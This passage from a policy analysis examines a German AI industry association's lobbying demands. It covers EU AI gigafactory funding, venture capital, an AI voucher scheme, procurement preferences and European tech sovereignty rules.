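In March the German government expected EuroHPC to choose up to five sites for AI gigafactories in the summer of 2026, but only the tender opened that summer, now for up to seven sites. The EU hopes for more than 10 billion euros of public money, including the member states' share, and another 20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Euronews reports in *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) that the sites are due to start operating in mid-2028. Bidders were still competing when Open Future reviewed the terms in September.

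Much of the public money is uncertain. The EU has committed only one billion euros so far, and member states must contribute at least as much. A further four billion depends on the EU budget after 2027. The EU's purchases at each site can't exceed 17 percent of the cost of that site's computing infrastructure.

German companies had complained about the funding before the tender opened. osna.fm's *German IT Leaders Cast Doubt on AI Gigafactory Plans Amid Funding Gap* quotes Achim Weiß, head of the cloud provider Ionos, as saying the project was dead if only four billion euros were available for five sites. Tim Höttges, head of Deutsche Telekom, said his company wouldn't build under such conditions. The final terms aren't obviously better, since five billion euros across seven sites is about 710 million each, compared with 800 million under the plan Weiß rejected.

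Even so, Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) lists Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the retail group behind Lidl, among the competitors. Threatening to withdraw is a normal way to bargain for subsidies, so the complaints don't prove the project is unviable. The German government supports at least one site in Germany, but insists that it be commercially self-sustaining.

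Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that whoever wins will depend on American chips. The forum's proposed check covers the cloud and computing providers in a consortium but not their hardware suppliers, so a fully European consortium could pass and still buy every processor from Nvidia.

The German government goes further than the association here. It wants at least some of the chips in the Gigafactories to come from a European designer, and it supports a joint European programme to develop AI chips. It also admits that Europe has no competitive processor cores or memory. European-designed chips might therefore make up a small share of the chips in the first Gigafactories. Relying on them for most of the work would probably make the sites less competitive.

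### Data protection and public registers

The association wants data-protection law adapted to AI, but the only affected law it names in the register is the Federal Data Protection Act. Changing that act alone would achieve little, because the main rules on using personal data to train AI are in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the Bundestag can't amend.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing into the GDPR that companies can rely on a "legitimate interest" when they develop AI with personal data. The proposal, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, would address the legal uncertainty that the association complains about. Privacy groups objected that it would weaken people's control over their data, since a company relying on this ground doesn't ask for consent first.

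The conflict with the association's appeal to European values is especially clear in the case for LEAM. In 2021 Bienert argued that American and Chinese providers didn't care about the European understanding of data protection, and the study listed weaker data protection among the disadvantages of relying on foreign models. The association could reply that it wants clearer rules and the same level of protection, but readers can't judge this because it doesn't name in the register which provisions it wants to change.

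The association is similarly vague about other data. None of its 15 registered demands specifically concerns open government data or training data. In their joint paper, the association and eco ask for data for European base models, but they don't specify which data or who should provide it. The gap is surprising because LEAM's supporters had counted the lack of good data among Germany's main weaknesses, and 58 percent of the experts in the feasibility study named free models and available training data as prerequisites.

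Since June 2025 the association has asked for linked public registers and fully automated official procedures. It also wants to oblige authorities to introduce AI, according to the Lobbyregister's *Modernisierung und Digitalisierung von Registern* (2025). The demand would do more to create customers for AI companies than to supply them with data, since it would not give companies access to the registers.

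Germany has been working on this since the Register Modernisation Act of 2021, which uses each person's tax identification number as a common key across registers. Data-protection authorities objected that a common key makes it easier to combine separate records into a profile of someone. The act provides for an online overview where people can see which authorities have exchanged their data, which helps them discover misuse afterwards but doesn't prevent it. The fully automated procedures the association wants would add another risk, because an error in one register could lead to wrong decisions at several authorities before any official looks at the case.

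## How does it want AI startups to find capital and customers?

The association wants the state to bring more investors into venture capital (money for young, risky companies in exchange for shares), because computing time and data are of little use to a startup that runs out of money before it has customers. It also wants the state to buy from AI companies or help other firms do so.

### The gap in venture capital

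The United States invests six to eight times as much venture capital each year as the EU, according to a Bundestag paper citing the European Investment Bank. Relative to economic output, Chinese venture investment is five times Germany's. These figures cover startups of all kinds, and the gap in AI is wider. Stanford's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at about 109 billion dollars in the United States and 2 billion in Germany, although the American economy is only about six times as large. A few developers of very large models raised much of the American money, so the comparison partly reflects Germany's lack of such companies.

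Bitkom (2025) reports that 61 percent of German startups need venture capital within two years, 2.7 million euros on average. That is under a thousandth of the cost of an AI Gigafactory. Capital seems to be scarcer for companies that have found a market and want to grow quickly. Most successful German companies at this stage depend on investors from outside Europe, according to the Startup-Verband, the German startup association. In their joint paper, eco and the KI Bundesverband complain that such investors often gain strategic influence and that know-how leaves Europe with them.

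The association is nevertheless fairly open to foreign investment. The KI Bundesverband's *Wie verbessern wir die finanziellen Rahmenbedingungen für unser KI-Ökosystem?* (2021) treats foreign funding as a threat to sovereignty, citing the robot maker Kuka, which a Chinese company had bought. But it also opposes Germany's tighter screening of foreign investments, except for AI applications that could really harm public order or security. The association argued that Germany needs enough growth capital of its own before it makes foreign capital harder to get. That order is sensible for startups, but it means accepting foreign ownership until there is enough domestic capital.

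### Public funds and pension money

The association registered its current finance demands on 30 June 2025 in the Lobbyregister entry *Ausbau und Stärkung der Finanzierungslandschaft für Startups und Scaleups* (2025). The entry lists three public programmes but no sums.

| Programme | What it does | Size and state | What the association wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zukunftsfonds | Federal money for startups, largely through other investment funds | Ten billion euros up to 2030; launched in 2021 | Expansion |
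| EXIST | Grants for founders from universities and research institutes | Running since 1998; in 2025 the government chose ten regional Startup Factories, which can each get up to 10 million euros | Expansion |
| Deutschlandfonds | Public money and guarantees to attract private investment in industry, energy and startups | Launched in December 2025 with about 30 billion euros, meant to lead to investments of about 130 billion | Creation of the fund |

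In its register entry of June 2026, the association still asks the government to create the Deutschlandfonds, half a year after the fund was launched. The entry is therefore a poor guide to what the association now wants from the fund, such as a fixed share for AI.

In 2021 the KI Bundesverband wanted a quota for AI products in the Zukunftsfonds. It argued that AI companies have higher costs and longer development cycles than other software companies, and that existing funds tend to prefer conventional software. A quota would probably achieve little today, because so many startups can describe their product as AI. A stricter definition would have more effect, but it could force fund managers to back weak companies. A partner at the venture capital firm HV Capital and Rasmus Rothe of Merantix, who both invest in AI startups, helped write the paper requesting more public investment in such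 companies.

Pension funds and insurers could provide much more money than any of these programmes. According to the Deutscher Bundestag paper, European pension funds put 0.02 percent of their assets into venture capital, compared with about 2 percent in the United States. Germany also has fewer pension funds because workers' contributions pay for current pensions, leaving little to invest. The KI Bundesverband therefore proposed more funded pensions, private and within the statutory system.

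It justified this by citing expected returns that sometimes exceed 25 percent. Only the best venture funds earn that much, and nobody knows in advance which they will be. The better argument is that a pension fund with 2 percent of its assets in startups would lose at most that 2 percent if they all failed.

The association asks for stronger incentives for such investors but doesn't specify any. Bitkom wants changes to Solvency II, the EU rules that make insurers hold more capital against riskier investments. It also wants to double the WIN initiative, in which companies and investors pledged to invest about 12 billion euros by 2030. Looser capital rules would shift some risk to policyholders. The WIN pledges are voluntary and may include money that the companies would have invested anyway.

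The association also supports the "EU Inc.", a planned company form that would be the same across the EU. Company law currently differs between member states, which makes small cross-border investments expensive. The association wants uniform rules without extra paperwork for smaller companies. A common form would save legal fees, but it wouldn't make pension funds willing to invest.

### How the AI voucher would work

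The KI Bundesverband has worked out its AI voucher in much more detail than its ideas for the funds. Its August 2025 concept, *Einführung eines KI-VOUCHERS*, starts from the problem that smaller firms can't know whether an AI project will work until they have paid someone to prepare the data and test a model. It argues that Germany is falling behind, with about 12 percent of companies using AI compared with 27.6 percent in Denmark. The Danish figure matches Eurostat's survey for 2024, but that survey put Germany at almost 20 percent. The association seems to have compared different years, which makes the gap look about twice as large as it was.

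Companies with headquarters in Germany, fewer than 250 employees and at most 50 million euros in turnover could apply. These limits would exclude many of the larger family firms that Germans count as part of the Mittelstand. The supplier would have to be an AI startup, scaleup or smaller company based in Germany, or one from elsewhere in the EU with at least a branch in Germany. Hyperscalers couldn't be suppliers, but the concept has no rule against building a solution on an American model, so some of the subsidy could go to US companies as usage fees.

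The voucher would mainly pay for the AI company's services, and never for hardware alone. Each firm could receive up to 100,000 euros, split over three stages. The association leaves the subsidy rate open, but it wants at least two euros of private money for each public euro in the pilot phase, and at least three later. This implies the state would pay at most a third of the cost at first and a quarter later.

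Suppose a machine builder with 120 employees wants cameras that detect faulty parts, and the state pays a third:

| Stage | What the firm buys | Assumed cost (euros) | Voucher (euros) | Firm's share (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A study of the task and the data, a small test and a plan | 30,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | A working prototype, tested on real data against the current process | 90,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
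| 3 | A pilot in daily operation, connected to existing systems | 180,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Total | | 300,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

The firm would receive 30,000 euros on approval, 50,000 as it reaches the milestones and 20,000 after final acceptance. If it already had a prototype, it could go straight to the pilot and spend the money left over from the earlier stages on that. An earlier federal voucher programme, go-inno, offered a subsidy rate of 50 percent. At that rate, the same voucher would support a project of only 200,000 euros and fall short of the association's target for private money.

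The association suggests spending up to 20 million euros on a pilot year in 2026, and up to 100 million a year if the pilot works. That would pay for 200 full vouchers in the pilot and 1,000 a year after that, in a country with more than three million small and medium-sized companies. The programme could still help a few hundred AI startups, but it can't do much for national AI adoption unless other firms copy the successful projects.

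### Are paying customers better than grants?

The voucher appeals to startups mainly because the money arrives as revenue. The association says investors value paying customers more highly than grants. In its 2021 paper, it explains that an innovative startup's valuation can reach 30 times its revenue, so a euro of sales is worth much more to the founders than a euro of grant money. At that multiple, the machine builder's 300,000 euros could raise the supplier's valuation by as much as nine million euros.

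That is an upper limit, because investors pay such multiples when they expect revenue to recur and grow, while a subsidised pilot happens once. The startup also has to cover the cost of doing the work. The underlying point is still good, because a customer that pays two thirds of the bill shows that it finds the product useful, which a grant doesn't. This also favours a low subsidy rate, since a customer's decision to buy shows less when the state pays most of the price.

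The bigger worry is that the state would pay for projects that firms would have bought anyway. The KI Bundesverband wants to measure this by asking recipients whether the project would have taken place "in the same form" without the subsidy, with spot checks of the answers. This test is weak because recipients have a reason to say no, and a firm that would merely have started a few months later can truthfully say no. The same problem affects the association's main evidence, an evaluation of go-inno in which 92 percent of firms said they couldn't have used the advice in the same form without support.

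If too many firms apply, a lottery would be a much better test, because the government could compare winners with losers. The Dutch government did this with research vouchers in 2004, and the planning bureau CPB found that about eight in ten vouchers led to projects that firms wouldn't otherwise have commissioned. Those vouchers paid for work by public research institutes, so the result may not apply to AI companies, but it suggests that the association could be right about the effect even though its proposed test is poor.

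Its other example is Digital Jetzt, a federal programme for digital investment, in which 134.3 million euros in grants accompanied 447.1 million euros of investment. The concept also lists the firms' additional revenue as about 447 million euros, which looks like a copying error.

The association is also too optimistic about fraud. It argues that the risk is lower because both the customer and the supplier would have to take part. But both gain if the supplier inflates the invoice and secretly returns part of the money to the customer. The proposed random audits and blacklisting of offenders would do more to prevent this.

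The requirement that every supplier have a base in Germany may also create a legal problem and might have to be dropped. To comply with EU limits on subsidies, the association relies on an exemption for small amounts, currently up to 300,000 euros per company over three years. The exemption doesn't cover aid that depends on buying domestic goods or services instead of imported ones.

The parliamentary group of the SPD, a governing coalition party, has since proposed an AI voucher that firms could spend with any European provider on advice, implementation, data preparation and training. BITMi, which represents more than 2,500 mid-sized IT companies, welcomed the idea and asked the government to introduce it quickly and with little paperwork. This support again comes from the selling side, since BITMi's members would be likely suppliers.

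The government doesn't seem to have adopted the voucher. The association still listed it among its demands at the end of June 2026, halfway through the year it had proposed for the pilot.

### Can the state buy German?

The association also wants the state to buy from AI startups. In 2021 it complained that public buyers demanded too much paperwork and avoided risk, so contracts went to established companies. It wanted simpler applications and more checks during projects. According to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), it now asks for centrally coordinated federal procurement, with the state as anchor customer, and new legal grounds for awarding contracts specifically to German AI companies.

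Central coordination could give a startup one sales contact instead of dozens. But it could also hurt the startups the association wants to help, because central buyers tend to sign large framework contracts that small companies can't fulfil. For this reason, German law normally requires authorities to divide large contracts into smaller lots.

The preference for German companies is the most doubtful part. The association wants to change the competition act (GWB), which contains the basic procurement rules, and the procurement ordinance (VgV), which sets out the procedures. These rules apply mainly to contracts above EU thresholds, which in 2026 are 140,000 euros for services bought by federal ministries and 216,000 euros for most other authorities. Above these thresholds, EU law requires buyers to treat bidders from all member states equally. The Bundestag can't allow an authority to reject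 a better French offer because the company is French, so the demand as worded is almost certainly unlawful.

Smaller contracts, which are probably more realistic for a young startup, fall under different rules that the association doesn't mention. Authorities have more freedom in awarding them, but they still can't discriminate if companies from other member states are likely to be interested.

International commitments also limit any preference for European companies. Under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, the EU and the United States open many larger public contracts to each other's companies, including contracts for computer services. Governments can make exceptions for essential security interests, but they have to justify them. China hasn't joined the agreement, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that bidders from countries without such an agreement have no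 right to equal treatment. Germany can therefore exclude Chinese suppliers fairly easily, although its authorities depend much more on American ones. American companies can also bid through subsidiaries in the EU.

Authorities could achieve much of the association's goal by choosing suppliers for the properties of their products instead of their nationality. For example, a contract can require that no foreign government can access the data, or that the authority can switch suppliers at reasonable cost. An authority can also pay a company to develop something new and then buy the result, under a procedure called an innovation partnership. German startups would have a fair chance in such competitions, as would startups from Paris or Warsaw.

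In August 2025 the cabinet adopted a bill to speed up procurement. It would let federal authorities place orders of up to 50,000 euros without a formal tender, enough for a feasibility study but not a pilot like the machine builder's. For startups this may be more useful than a national preference, and much easier to defend in court. In a motion, members of the Bundestag ask the government to act as an anchor customer for trustworthy European and open-source AI, which would at least avoid discriminating between EU member states.

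### The Deutschland-Stack

The association would like much of this public demand to go to the Deutschland-Stack. In the Lobbyregister's *Aufbau eines Deutschland-Stacks* (2025), it asks for a platform that combines domestic AI models, secure cloud services and common standards. The platform should include foundation models that authorities can combine as needed, language models for specialised fields, and applications for particular sectors.

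The government's plan, by contrast, focuses mainly on shared components that federal, state and local authorities can all use, such as cloud services, digital identity and open standards. It includes AI and makes sovereignty a criterion for choosing products, but it doesn't depend on German models.

Open standards are probably safer than a requirement to use domestic models. Black Forest Labs, the best-known model developer on the association's board, makes image models, which can't summarise a case file for an official. If the platform required domestic models, authorities would depend on a handful of suppliers and might have to accept a weaker product. With open standards, they can use a German model where it is good enough and replace it if something better appears. They can also run a freely available foreign model on German machines, which keeps the data in Germany and prevents the developer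 from switching the model off. The association wants open standards too, so its members would have to compete with such models for these contracts.

### The European preference

The EU may soon give public buyers stronger grounds for preferring European suppliers. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission presented its Tech Sovereignty Package. Wired-Gov's *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists its main parts as a Cloud and AI Development Act, a revised Chips Act, an open-source strategy and a roadmap for digitalisation and AI in energy. The cloud and AI act is also meant to mobilise investment and greatly expand digital infrastructure, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposed act.

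Its rules for public buyers are based on a risk assessment. Member states would decide which public activities matter for maintaining public order, and this would set the "assurance level" that a cloud or AI service must meet. eco (2026) describes a draft with four levels, in which the Commission could also decide which non-EU countries count as trustworthy. Unlike the preference the association demands, this one would be European rather than German and would depend on how sensitive the task is.

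Bitkom (2026) broadly welcomed the package and asked for speed. eco, the association's co-author in 2025, warned against blanket exclusions and digital protectionism. None of the 15 demands in the association's register entry of 29 June concerns the act. The association would presumably like a preference for European suppliers, given the European AI Forum's letter on AI Gigafactories. But strict rules might hurt some of its members, because a German startup that runs on Amazon's cloud or uses an American model could fail the higher levels.

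The most detailed objections come from public banks, which use the same cloud services as the authorities and don't want similar rules to apply to them. Their association, VÖB, warns in *Risikobasiertes Management digitaler Abhängigkeiten als Grundlage für die europäische Souveränität* (2026) that levels 3 and 4 could in practice admit only providers under EU control. It expects longer procurement, more work for buyers and possibly fewer suppliers, and fears that strict rules could cut authorities off from important AI developments. It doesn't quantify these effects, which would be hard to estimate in advance because they depend on how many activities each member state puts in the upper levels.

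VÖB would rather judge a service by whether the customer can control, audit and leave it. It says customers can keep control of data on a global cloud by holding the encryption keys. This works well for stored files but less well for AI, because a model normally has to process requests unencrypted. The test would also leave some of the risk in place because, as VÖB accepts, foreign laws can apply to data wherever it is stored, and sharp price rises or tariffs can have much the same effect as an export ban.

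But ownership alone is also a poor test, for AI services as well as Gigafactories. VÖB warns of "pseudo-sovereignty", where a provider is European only on paper. The KI Bundesverband's voucher and procurement demand are open to this objection because they select suppliers by where they are based, regardless of which models or chips those suppliers use.

The Commission has also proposed a Public Procurement Act, which could change the general rules that now hinder the association. On 9 September 2026 Bitkom (2026) responded that the state, as a major customer, will help decide whether Europe becomes more sovereign. Paying more for a supplier that no foreign government can order to stop may well be worthwhile for tax records or police work, but it is much harder to justify for a chatbot that tells residents when the town hall is open.
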